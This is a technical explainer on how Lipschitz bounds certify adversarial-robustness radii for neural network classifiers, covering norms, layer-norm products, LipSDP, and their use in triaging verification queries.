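# The largest perturbation radius a Lipschitz bound can certify, and its use in sorting robustness verification queries

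## How a Lipschitz bound answers a robustness query

A Lipschitz bound is a number that limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. In machine learning, it is used to guard against adversarial examples, which are inputs that a neural network labels differently from ordinary ones even though the difference is too small for a person to notice. Suppose a network scores "cat" 2 points above "dog" for an image, and this lead can shrink by at most 10 points for each unit of change in the image. Then no change smaller than 0.2 units can make "dog" score higher than "cat".

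The division takes almost no time. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) put the computation at a single forward pass (one ordinary run of the network on the input) if the bound is already known. Programs that decide the same question exactly can be very slow, so the resulting radius, 0.2 in the example, is useful as a first check on a large batch of inputs. This sorting, called triage, clears the easy inputs and leaves only the rest for the slow program. How many inputs it clears depends heavily on how tight the bound is.

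### The query

A classifier gives each input x one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. A verification query specifies a network, an input x, a distance ε and a norm (a way of measuring distance). The question is whether the network's prediction stays the same for every input within ε of x. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines these inputs as the ball of all points x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε.

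The subscript p specifies the norm and is usually 1, 2 or ∞. The size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates for p = 1, the Euclidean length for p = 2, and the largest absolute change in any coordinate for p = ∞. For example, if one pixel of a two-pixel image changes by 0.3 and the other by −0.4, the size of the change is 0.7 for p = 1, 0.5 for p = 2 and 0.4 for p = ∞. In two dimensions, the three balls are a diamond, a disc and a square, respectively. At equal ε, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc fits inside the square.

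In high dimensions, the three norms can give very different sizes for the same change. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, and a change of 0.1 in each has size 0.1 for p = ∞, 2.8 for p = 2 and 78.4 for p = 1. A value of ε therefore means little without a stated norm. The norm also determines which adversarial changes the query covers. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) describes those under p = ∞ as small changes to every feature, and those under p = 1 as tending to be sparse, in the extreme altering a single feature.

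Let c be the predicted class and f_j(x) the score of class j. The margin against a rival j is m_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x), and "the margin", with no rival named, is the smallest of these. A network keeps its prediction exactly as long as no margin drops below zero, so answering the query means checking whether any m_j is negative somewhere in the ball. Szász and colleagues build the subtraction into the network as one extra layer, so a verifier only has to check that no output goes negative. The scores are the raw ones. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, but the calculation can ignore it because it never changes their order.

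### What verifiers promise

A verifier is a program that takes a query and returns "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes these as 1, −1 and 0, where −1 comes with a counterexample, which is an input inside the ball that gets a different label. A verifier is sound if it never returns "robust" for a non-robust input.

Completeness has more than one definition. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. They point out that, under this definition, a program that searches for adversarial examples and returns "true" whenever the search fails is complete, even though it is unsound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a complete verifier to produce a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Triage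 needs this stricter definition because the complete verifier runs last and must resolve every query the faster checks leave undecided. An incomplete verifier is sound but may fail to certify a robust input.

In practice, even a complete verifier can run out of time before it reaches an answer. Complete verification is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units (units that pass positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero), so no known method solves every query in polynomial time. The leading complete verifiers use branch and bound, which tries a quick, sound check on the whole problem, splits the problem in two if the check fails, and repeats on each part. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tested α,β-CROWN, one of the best known of these verifiers, on queries that were robust by construction, and recorded a timeout whenever 360 seconds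 passed without a proof.

A Lipschitz check is an incomplete verifier of a particularly simple kind. It can return "robust" or "unknown", and nothing else.

### From the margin to a radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function h is the smallest number L for which |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ holds for every pair of points x and y. A Lipschitz bound is any number that someone has proved to be at least that large. Let L_j be such a bound for the margin m_j, in the norm of the query. (The letter is overworked in this field: L_p names a norm, L_j a bound for rival j.)

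Now add a perturbation δ to x. The margin against j can fall by at most L_j times the size of δ:

m_j(x + δ) ≥ m_j(x) − L_j‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays positive while ‖δ‖ is smaller than m_j(x)/L_j, so within that distance class j cannot overtake class c. The prediction survives only if no rival overtakes, and the rival with the smallest ratio sets the limit:

r(x) = min over j ≠ c of m_j(x)/L_j

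Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove the guarantee in this form and illustrate it with a one-dimensional graph. They draw two lines from the point (x, m_j(x)), with slopes L_j and −L_j, and the margin's curve must stay inside the double cone between them. The curve therefore cannot reach zero before the descending line does, at distance m_j(x)/L_j. Two scores could tie at exactly that distance, so a cautious program certifies only radii strictly below r(x).

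Neither the margin nor the Lipschitz constant measures robustness on its own. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger, which looks like greater confidence, but it also makes every Lipschitz constant ten times larger, so the certified radius doesn't change.

The bound may be global, valid for all inputs, or local, valid only within some distance R of x. A local bound is usually smaller, which gives a larger ratio, but the proof then holds only for perturbations within that distance, so the certified radius is the smaller of the ratio and R. Hein and Andriushchenko, who gave the earlier version of the guarantee, use local bounds and choose R to make this radius as large as possible. Methods for computing L_j range from multiplying one number per layer to solving a large optimisation problem, and the argument above holds for all of them.

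### Gradients and the dual norm

The Lipschitz constant of a smooth function is its steepest slope, which depends on the norm used in the query. The gradient g of the margin m_j lists the margin's rate of change in each coordinate. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the margin changes at a rate equal to the inner product of g and δ, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The steepest slope at a point is the largest value this sum can take when δ has size 1 in the query's norm.

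If p = ∞, every coordinate can move by a full unit in its most damaging direction, and the sum reaches |g_1| + |g_2| + …, which is the L_1 norm of the gradient. If p = 1, the coordinates share a single unit, and the worst perturbation puts all of it on the most sensitive coordinate, so the sum is the largest |g_i|, the L_∞ norm. If p = 2, the worst direction is along the gradient, and the sum is the gradient's Euclidean length, the L_2 norm. Hölder's inequality covers every p from 1 to ∞, since it bounds the inner product by ‖g‖_q·‖δ‖_p when 1/p + 1/q = 1. The L_q norm is the dual of the L_p norm, and L_j is the largest dual norm that the gradient of m_j attains. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, gives the same pairing for the same range of p.

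A margin of 2 whose gradient is (3, −4) everywhere gives these radii:

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm | L_j | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | q = ∞ | 4 | 0.50 |
| p = 2 | q = 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| p = ∞ | q = 1 | 7 | 0.29 |

For linear classifiers, whose gradient is the same everywhere, Hein and Andriushchenko show that the radius is exact, meaning that a step just beyond it in the worst direction changes the label. In a deep network the gradient varies from point to point, so the formula has to use the steepest slope for the whole distance. ReLU networks also have kinks where no gradient exists. Weng and colleagues use one-sided directional derivatives there instead, and the same guarantee holds.

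The radius is guaranteed only if L_j is at least as large as the gradient norm at every point near x. Taking the biggest norm found at many random points can miss the true maximum, which makes L_j too small and the radius too big. The CLEVER score of Weng and colleagues refines this method. It takes the maximum gradient norm in each of 500 batches of 1,024 sampled points, fits an extreme value distribution to those maxima, and uses the distribution's upper end as an estimate of L_j. On the image network Inception-v3, the resulting Euclidean radius was larger than the distance to an adversarial example found by an attack for 15 to 25 per cent of the images, depending on which wrong class the attack aimed at. For two other networks the share was 4 per cent or less. CLEVER is useful for comparing networks, but in triage it would mark some non-robust inputs as robust, which is why Chen and Liu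 (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, call it an estimate and "not a certificate".

### One bound for all the outputs

Many methods give a single bound L for the whole list of scores F, with Euclidean distance on both sides: ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. The radius then has an extra factor of √2 in the denominator, making it margin/(√2·L).

The factor √2 comes from how fast two scores can approach each other. If a perturbation δ lowers the predicted class's score by a and raises a rival's by b, the margin shrinks by a + b. The Lipschitz bound on F limits a² + b² to at most (L‖δ‖)², so a + b is largest when a and b both equal L‖δ‖/√2. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove this version in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and use it both to train networks and to check them.

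The factor √2 applies to the Euclidean norm. When the same L_p norm measures inputs and outputs, Brau and colleagues give the general factor as 2^(1/q). For p = ∞ the factor is 2, since each score can change by as much as L‖δ‖. For p = 1 it is 1, because the changes in the two scores can add up to at most L‖δ‖.

Bounding each margin separately can give a larger certified radius and never needs to give a smaller one. The argument just given shows that √2·L is a valid Lipschitz bound for every margin, so the true constant of m_j is at most √2·L and may be much smaller. For example, suppose a classifier has one input x and scores 10x + 1 for "cat" and 10x for "dog". The two scores always change by the same amount, so the margin is 1 everywhere and no perturbation can change the label. Bounding the margin directly gives L_dog = 0 and an infinite radius, while the single bound L = 10√2 for the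 pair of scores gives a radius of 1/(√2·L) = 0.05.

The comparison holds only between true constants or between bounds from the same method; a loose bound on a margin can still be worse than a tight bound on the whole output. Separate bounds also take longer to compute, because there is one for each pair of classes. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) measured this tradeoff on small networks with 100 classes. Bounding the rival classes one at a time took 98 seconds on average, and computing a single combined bound took 6. The combined bound was larger, at 350 instead of 72, and the certified radius shrank in proportion.

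Tsuzuku and colleagues devised an intermediate method and used it for their own measurements. They bound all the layers except the last with one number, L_sub, and then use the last layer's weights directly. If w_c and w_j are the rows of weights that produce the scores of classes c and j, then L_sub·‖w_c − w_j‖ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the margin between them. L_sub takes a lot of computation, but it is computed only once for the whole network, and each pair of classes then adds one subtraction. The resulting bound is never worse than the √2 formula with the same L_sub and the exact norm of the last layer.

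### Sorting the queries

The triage rule compares ε with r(x). If ε is below r(x), the network is robust within ε of x, which settles the query. If ε is above r(x), the query is undecided, not refuted, since a small r(x) may reflect either an input close to another class or a loose bound.

A Lipschitz bound can confirm robustness with little computation but cannot refute it. An adversarial attack, which also takes little computation, can refute robustness by searching for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Any such perturbation within ε is a counterexample, so the answer to the query is "not robust". Failing to find one does not prove robustness, because a better attack might succeed.

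Suppose a network with three classes labels three images "cat", and the query is whether each label stays the same under every Euclidean perturbation of size up to ε = 0.3. The Lipschitz bounds are L_dog = 4 and L_fox = 10.

| Image | Margin over dog | Margin over fox | The two ratios | r(x) | Attack within 0.3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.75 and 0.50 | 0.50 | not needed | robust |
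| B | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.20 | finds nothing | undecided |
| C | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.10 and 0.40 | 0.10 | succeeds at 0.22 | not robust |

Only image B goes on to the complete verifier. On image A the dog is the runner-up, but the fox determines the radius because the margin over the fox can shrink faster. A program that compared only the two highest scores and divided by L_dog would report 0.75, which is unsound. If the only bound available were a single L = 8 for all three scores, the looser formula would give image A a radius of 3.0/(√2·8), about 0.27, and A would also go to the complete verifier.

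One radius can also settle more than one query. Image A's radius of 0.50 settles every query with ε below 0.50, which saves work when the same inputs are queried at several values of ε. The radius also helps test the software, because an attack that finds a counterexample inside r(x) shows that there is an error in either the bound or the code.

"Robust" here means that the prediction is stable, not necessarily correct. Brau and colleagues stress that a network that is confidently wrong at x can be certified to stay wrong all around x. The usual score for a test set is therefore verified robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the check certifies at the stated radius.

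### Certified radius and exact radius

The maximum verifiable radius is the largest radius that a given bound can certify at a given input, and r(x) denotes its value for the bounds L_j. Most papers use the term "certified radius". Others use "certificate" or "certified lower bound", and Tsuzuku and colleagues use "guarded area". All of these depend on the method as well as the network, so a better bound gives a larger radius for the same network and input.

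The exact robustness radius depends on the network alone. It is the distance from x to the nearest input that gets a different label. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) keeps the two apart by definition, assigning the exact value to complete verifiers and a lower bound to incomplete ones, and treats the size of the lower bound as the measure of how tight a method is. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) draws the same line between an "exact" and an "approximate" robustness radius. A complete verifier can locate the exact value by repeated queries, halving the range of possible radii each time. An attack limits it from above, since the exact radius cannot exceed the distance of any counterexample. For every input, then,

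r(x) ≤ exact radius ≤ distance of the nearest counterexample found

The width of that interval determines how many queries stay undecided, and it can be very large on an ordinary network. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured both ends on a small image classifier trained without regard to its Lipschitz constant. The median radius they could certify was 0.012 in Euclidean distance, and the median distance of the adversarial examples they found was 0.97. At ε = 0.5, neither check would settle the query for a typical image.

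They also estimated where the factor of eighty comes from. Their computed global Lipschitz bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant. Replacing the global constant with a local one would increase the radius by a further factor of 1.13. The distance to the nearest adversarial example their attack could find was 1.82 times the radius given by the local constant, which accounts for the rest. These figures are rough, because the constants were estimated from the largest gradients the search found and may be too low. Even so, they suggest that most of the loss comes from the computed bound L, and only a factor of about two from the step from margin to radius.

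The gap can be much narrower. *LEVIS* (2024) compared the two radii on networks that predict how power should flow through an electricity grid. For p = 2, a simple Lipschitz bound gave a radius of 12.88 and an exact solver gave 28.12. For p = 1, the radii were 4.80 and 47.28. The p = 1 calculation kept the divisor √2, which the general formula does not require in that norm. Removing it would shrink the gap from about tenfold to about sevenfold.

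## The product of layer norms

The simplest way to get a Lipschitz bound for a network is to multiply the bounds for its layers. If the first layer can stretch a change in its input by at most a factor of 3, and the second by at most 2, together they can stretch it by at most 6. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which also gave adversarial examples their name, used this product to measure how unstable a deep network could be. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, wrote that they knew of no earlier upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues later turned the product into a robustness certificate and gave rules for bounding most of the layers in an image classifier.

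The product is a global bound, so a program can compute it once per network and reuse it for every query. It is often far too large on ordinary networks, and a network with two inputs is enough to show why.

### How far one layer can stretch a change

A fully connected layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. If two inputs differ by a, the outputs differ by Wa, because b cancels. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest value of ‖Wa‖_p/‖a‖_p over all nonzero a, which is called the operator norm of W and written ‖W‖_p. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to compute it for each of the usual norms.

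The worst changes for p = ∞ and p = 1 have the same form as for a single gradient. For p = ∞, every coordinate moves by a full unit, and an output can change by the sum of the absolute values in its row of W, so the operator norm is the largest row sum. For p = 1, one coordinate takes the whole unit and affects the outputs through one column of W, so the operator norm is the largest column sum. For p = 2, it is the largest singular value of W, which is the length of the longest vector that W can produce from a vector of length 1. The matrix W1 = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] has these norms:

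| Norm | Rule | ‖W1‖_p |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | largest column sum of absolute values | 2 |
| p = 2 | largest singular value | √2 |
| p = ∞ | largest row sum of absolute values | 2 |

ReLU units add nothing to the product. If two numbers are both positive, ReLU leaves their difference unchanged. If both are negative, the difference disappears, and if they have opposite signs, it shrinks. This holds for every coordinate separately, so a layer of ReLU units never increases the distance between two points in any L_p norm, and its constant is 1. Scaman and Virmaux use the same value for several other common activation functions, including tanh and the sigmoid. For a network with weight matrices W_1 to W_K, the bound on the whole list of scores is then

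L = ‖W_K‖_p · … · ‖W_1‖_p

and the certified radius is the margin divided by 2^(1/q)·L, as for any bound on all the scores together.

### Computing the largest singular value

Row and column sums take one pass over the weights. The largest singular value takes more work, and the usual method is power iteration. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most, and the estimate is ‖Wv‖ for the final v.

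A layer cannot stretch a vector of length 1 by more than its largest singular value, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. Suppose a layer has two singular values, 2 and 1.9, and v starts halfway between their directions. After five rounds the estimate is 1.974. This makes the computed radius 1.3 per cent too large, or 14 per cent if ten layers have the same error.

The output of power iteration is therefore not a certificate on its own. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping it early gives "a false sense of security". A sound program needs a method that bounds the singular value from above, such as Gram iteration.

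### Convolutions, pooling and skip connections

A convolutional layer slides small filters of weights across an image. It is a linear map, so a matrix describes it, but that matrix is usually too large to build and decompose to find the norm for p = 2. Gouk and colleagues show that the norms for p = 1 and p = ∞ can be computed from the filter weights alone. For p = ∞, the norm is the largest sum of the absolute values of the weights that feed any one output channel. For p = 1, it is the largest such sum over the weights that read any one input channel.

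For p = 2, Szegedy and colleagues compute the operator norm of a convolution using the Fourier transform. At each frequency, the convolution acts on the channels as a small matrix, and the operator norm is the largest singular value of any of these matrices. Gouk and colleagues instead run power iteration with the convolution in place of W and the transposed convolution in place of the transpose of W. Deep learning libraries provide both operations, and the method automatically accounts for the layer's padding and step size.

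Rearranging the filter weights into a small matrix and taking its largest singular value can underestimate the layer's true norm. Gouk and colleagues found this shortcut in earlier work on training, and in their tests on random filters it gave very different answers from the true norm. For example, the weights (1, 1, −1) of a one-dimensional filter form a single row whose largest singular value is √3, or about 1.73. But the filter turns the repeating signal 1, 0, −1, 0 into 2, 1, −2, −1, which has √5 (about 2.24) times the Euclidean norm. A certificate based on the shortcut would give a radius 29 per cent too large.

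Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that multiplying the shortcut's value by √n gives an upper bound on the layer's norm, where n is the largest number of filter positions that cover the same input value. Here n is 3 and the bound is 3, well above the true norm.

The same count matters for max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window of an image. Its constant in the Euclidean norm is 1 only if the windows do not overlap, though Szegedy and colleagues and Gouk and colleagues both assign it 1. If windows of 3 by 3 pixels move two pixels at a time, one pixel can lie in four of them. When that pixel is the largest value in all four, raising it by 1 raises four outputs by 1, which is a change of Euclidean size 2, so a program that used 1 for such a layer would be unsound. The theorem of Tsuzuku and colleagues covers this case too, with n = 4 and a constant of √4 = 2.

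After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest of those numbers in absolute value. Tsuzuku and colleagues also combine it with the convolution before it and bound the pair as one linear map, which never gives a larger bound than the product of the two separate norms.

In a network with skip connections, a block outputs x + g(x), where g is a short chain of layers. The changes in the two terms can add, so the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus the bound for g. This rule ignores cancellation. If g(x) = −x/2, the block halves every change, but the rule gives 1.5. The rule never gives a skip block a bound below 1, and ten successive blocks whose inner chains each have a bound of 1 get a total bound of 2^10 = 1,024.

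Scaman and Virmaux's AutoLip algorithm combines all these rules and handles any network that can be differentiated automatically. It goes through the operations from input to output. At each one, it multiplies the bound of every incoming value by the operation's steepest slope with respect to that value, then adds the results. For a plain chain of layers, this gives the product of the layer norms.

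### A two-layer network worked in full

For example, a network with two inputs and two classes could have the matrix W1 above as its first layer, followed by ReLU, and the identity matrix as its output layer, so that the ReLU outputs are the class scores. For the input x = (1, 0.2), the first layer gives 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Both are positive, so ReLU does not change them, and the margin is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

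The exact radius is easy to find for a network this small. While both units are positive, the margin is (x_1 + x_2) − (x_1 − x_2) = 2x_2, which depends only on the second input. The two scores tie when x_2 falls from 0.2 to 0. This changes only one coordinate, so its size is 0.2 in every norm. Changing x_1 too doesn't help an attacker, because neither unit can reach zero within that distance. The exact radius is therefore 0.2 for p = 1, 2 and ∞.

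The product bound for the scores is ‖W1‖_p times 1, the norm of the identity. Multiplying by 2^(1/q) turns it into a bound on the margin:

| Norm | ‖W1‖_p | 2^(1/q) | Bound on the margin | Certified radius | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| p = 2 | √2 | √2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| p = ∞ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The product of layer norms, the easiest bound to compute, gives the exact radius for p = 1 and p = 2 but only half of it for p = ∞. That loss comes entirely from multiplying the layer norms, not from using a global bound that must also cover inputs far from x, where the network could be steeper. The margin's gradient can only be (0, 2) when both units are on, (1, 1) or (−1, 1) when one is on, and (0, 0) when both are off. The largest sum of absolute values among these is 2, so the true global Lipschitz constant for p = ∞ is 2. Dividing the margin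 by this constant would give the exact radius of 0.2.

Under p = ∞, both inputs can move by 1, and the product combines two worst cases that can't happen together. Moving the inputs by (−1, −1) lowers the first score by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. Moving them by (1, −1) raises the second score by 2 and leaves the first unchanged. The product bound of 4 would require the first score to fall by 2 while the second rises by 2, but x_1 can't move in both directions at once. For p = 1 and p = 2, the change (0, −1) is a worst case for both layers, so taking the product doesn't loosen the bound.

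### Converting a radius from one norm to another

A certificate in one norm also implies a certificate in the others. Because the three balls are nested, a radius certified for a larger ball holds for the smaller ones unchanged. Going the other way, the radius has to shrink. A cube with half-width s in d dimensions has corners at Euclidean distance s√d from its centre, so it fits inside a ball of radius r only if s is at most r/√d. A certified radius r converts as follows:

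| Certified for | Valid for p = 1 | Valid for p = 2 | Valid for p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | r | r/√d | r/d |
| p = 2 | r | r | r/√d |
| p = ∞ | r | r | r |

In the two-input network, the p = 2 radius of 0.2 converts to 0.2/√2, or about 0.141, for p = ∞. This is larger than the 0.1 from the direct p = ∞ bound, so it certifies a query at ε = 0.12 that the direct bound leaves undecided. Every converted radius is valid, so a program can compute all three products, convert the resulting radii to the query's norm, and keep the largest.

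The conversion depends on d, the number of inputs, and for images it greatly reduces the radius. For a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, going from p = 2 to p = ∞ divides the radius by 28. In a network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained to have a small bound, a median Euclidean radius of 1.02 became 0.036 for p = ∞. They note that Kolter and Wong, using a much slower method designed for p = ∞, had certified more than 94 per cent of inputs at a radius of 0.1 on the same architecture.

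However, the factor √d applies only once, at the input, while the direct p = ∞ bound can become looser at every layer.

### Why the loss compounds with depth

Stacking ten copies of W1, with the ReLUs left out to keep the arithmetic simple, shows how the overestimate grows with depth. W1 times W1 is twice the identity matrix, so ten copies multiply every input by 2^5 = 32, and the true Lipschitz constant is 32 in every norm. The p = 2 product is (√2)^10, which is also 32. The p = ∞ product is 2^10 = 1,024, which is too large by a factor of √2 per layer, or 32 over ten layers. Converting the p = 2 result to the ∞-norm would add only a single factor of √2.

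If the product of layer norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant by a factor of 1.5 per layer, the total overestimate is a factor of about 58 over ten layers and more than 3,000 over twenty. The certified radius shrinks by the same factor. With ten such layers, an input that the true Lipschitz constant would certify to a radius of 0.58 is certified only to 0.01.

Without ReLUs, a program could compute the exact Lipschitz constant by multiplying the weight matrices and taking the norm of the result. ReLUs make the product depend on which units are on, which varies with the input. The true constant is the largest norm over all the on-off patterns that some input can produce. Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing it is NP-hard even for two layers, so fast methods compute an upper bound instead.

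They also explain how large the excess can be for p = 2. Each layer stretches one input direction most and maps it to an output direction. The product is exact only if each layer's output direction, after the ReLUs, lines up with the input direction that the next layer stretches most. ReLUs can improve this alignment only by switching coordinates off, and the best choice keeps those where the two directions agree in sign. For random directions in a large layer, the best alignment is about 1/π. If each layer also has one singular value much larger than the rest, the product is too large by a factor of about π per activation layer. For five linear layers with four activation layers between them, the total factor is about π^4, or roughly 100.

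This is an idealised case. Scaman and Virmaux point out that the directions in a real network aren't independent and that the second singular value may not be small, so they treat the factor of 100 as the best improvement one could hope for. Their method, SeqLip, achieves part of this improvement by bounding each pair of neighbouring layers together and searching for the worst on-off pattern between them. For layers of up to about 20 units it can try every pattern, which gives a true upper bound. For larger layers it uses gradient ascent, which can miss the worst pattern and give a bound that is too small. The error was at most 1 per cent wherever they could check it, but a bound that may be even slightly too small can't support a certificate.

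*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives another reason for the excess besides misaligned directions. ReLU and max pooling usually shrink distances, but the product leaves out this shrinkage. Up to the last convolutional layer, the paper's layer-by-layer bounds were 2,510 for the image classifier AlexNet and 9.67 × 10^12 for the much deeper GoogleNet.

These totals aren't entirely overestimates, since a real network may stretch some changes a great deal, but they are too large to certify anything useful. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier listed bounds for all eight weight layers of AlexNet, including the last three, which are fully connected. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, but their product is about 793,000, so even a margin of 10 would certify a Euclidean radius of only 0.000009.

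Szegedy and colleagues stress that such large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist. If a network's product of layer norms is very large, sorting queries with the bound leaves almost all of them undecided.

### The product against an exact solver

The power-flow networks in *LEVIS* are small enough that the product can be compared with an exact answer. Each predicts how much power three generators should produce, given the demand at three points of a standard nine-node test grid. Chehade, Li and their co-authors made 1,000 training and test cases by varying the usual demands of 125, 90 and 100 megawatts by 10 per cent and solving the power-flow equations for each. They trained a three-layer ReLU network on 80 per cent of the cases and required its outputs to stay within the generators' physical limits.

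The exact method searches for the nearest set of demands at which the network breaks the requirement. It represents each ReLU by a variable that is either 0 or 1, and an optimisation program then finds the minimum distance. The baseline is the product of layer norms. The team repeated the experiment on five independently trained networks and reported these radii, in megawatts:

| Norm | Product bound | Exact solver | Ratio |
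|---|---|---|---|
| p = ∞ | 4.52 | 16.24 | 3.6 |
| p = 1 | 4.80 | 47.28 | 9.9 |
| p = 2 | 12.88 | 28.12 | 2.2 |

The ratios are rough because the baseline divides by √2 in every norm and measures the gap between two outputs, whereas the generator limits apply to each output separately. For p = ∞, such a gap requires a divisor of 2, which would reduce 4.52 to 3.20 and raise the ratio to about 5.

The exact radii also suggest why the p = 1 result is so poor. The p = 2 radius is almost exactly √3 times the p = ∞ radius. If both come from the same network, the nearest violation under p = ∞ must change all three demands by about 16 megawatts each. A change to one demand alone is safe up to 47 megawatts. The p = 1 product multiplies the largest column sums, as if a change concentrated on a single value had the largest effect at every layer.

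Much of the p = 1 gap is avoidable. If we again assume a single network, the p = 2 radius of 12.88 is also valid for p = 1, and using it instead of 4.80 reduces the ratio from 9.9 to 3.7. For p = ∞ it converts to 12.88/√3, or 7.44, which is larger than the direct 4.52. The conversion loses little because there are only three inputs, and losses compound little across only three layers.

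## Semidefinite programming bounds

Semidefinite programming gives a smaller bound on the Euclidean Lipschitz constant than the product of layer norms, because it treats the layers together and uses more of the known properties of ReLU units. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known version, LipSDP.

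LipSDP can take hours on networks for which the product takes less than a second, but it runs only once per network. Any reduction in the bound L then increases the certified radius for every query, and halving L doubles the radius.

### What a ReLU can do to a change

Suppose that a change in the image changes the number entering a ReLU unit by u and the number leaving it by z. The slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so z can't have the opposite sign to u and can't be larger in size. One inequality captures both facts:

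z(u − z) ≥ 0

The product of layer norms uses only the limit on the size of each unit's slope, so it allows for a unit whose output falls when its input rises, which no ReLU does. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, show the difference with two units that share an input, combined as ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x). If each unit's slope could be anything from −1 to 1, the result could change by up to 5 per unit of x. With slopes from 0 to 1, it can change by at most 3.

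### The matrix inequality

A network with one hidden layer computes W_2·ReLU(W_1x + b_1) + b_2. If its input x changes by a, the ReLU inputs change by u = W_1a. Let z be the resulting change in the ReLU outputs. The network's output then changes by W_2z, so L is a valid Lipschitz bound if ‖W_2z‖² ≤ L²‖a‖² for every x and a.

LipSDP gives each hidden unit a multiplier t_i ≥ 0 and looks for multipliers that satisfy

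‖W_2z‖² − L²‖a‖² + 2·Σ t_i·z_i(u_i − z_i) ≤ 0

for every a and every z, including values of z that no ReLU layer could produce. In a real ReLU layer the sum is never negative, so the first two terms together can't be positive, which proves the bound. Because a and z can now vary freely, the condition is the same as a matrix inequality:

[[−L²·I, W_1ᵀT], [T·W_1, W_2ᵀW_2 − 2T]] ⪯ 0

T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. The symbol ⪯ 0 means that the matrix M on the left is negative semidefinite, so vᵀMv is never positive for any vector v. Each block has a simple role:

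- The top-left block subtracts L² times the squared size of the input change.
- The bottom-right block adds the squared size of the output change, through W_2ᵀW_2, and subtracts the 2t_i·z_i² terms of the ReLU constraints.
- The two off-diagonal blocks connect the input to the hidden units through W_1 and supply the terms in t_i·z_i·u_i.

L² and the multipliers appear only linearly, so finding the smallest L² is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem whose global minimum solvers can find.

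For example, suppose a classifier has one input and the margin ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1, which equals |x| − 1. Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. With L = 1 and both multipliers equal to 1, the left side of the condition simplifies to −(a − z_1 + z_2)², which is never positive, so LipSDP proves a bound of 1. At x = 3 the margin is 2, so the product bound certifies a radius of 1 and LipSDP certifies a radius of 2. The LipSDP radius is exact because the margin reaches zero at x = 1.

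### Biases and impossible patterns

The biases b_1 and b_2 cancel when two outputs are subtracted, so they don't appear in the matrix inequality, and the bound must hold for every choice of biases with the same weights. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and has slope 1 everywhere. Adding a bias of 1 to each unit gives ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which has slope 2 between −1 and 1, where both units are active. LipSDP gives 2 for both functions, so the radius it certifies for the function without biases is half what the exact Lipschitz constant would give. Kuang and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow in proportion to the number of units in a layer, and that it compounds with depth.

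LipSDP in effect approximates the steepest slope over all on-off patterns of the ReLUs, including patterns that no input produces. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) calls this slope the formal global Lipschitz constant. It proves that, for a single margin and one hidden layer, the LipSDP bound is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times this constant. The certified radius is then at least about 80 per cent of the radius the formal constant would give.

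### Variants and their cost

The version with one multiplier per hidden unit is LipSDP-Neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier for a whole layer, which is faster but gives a looser bound. On networks with a single hidden layer, Fazlyab and colleagues measured these times:

| Hidden units | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |

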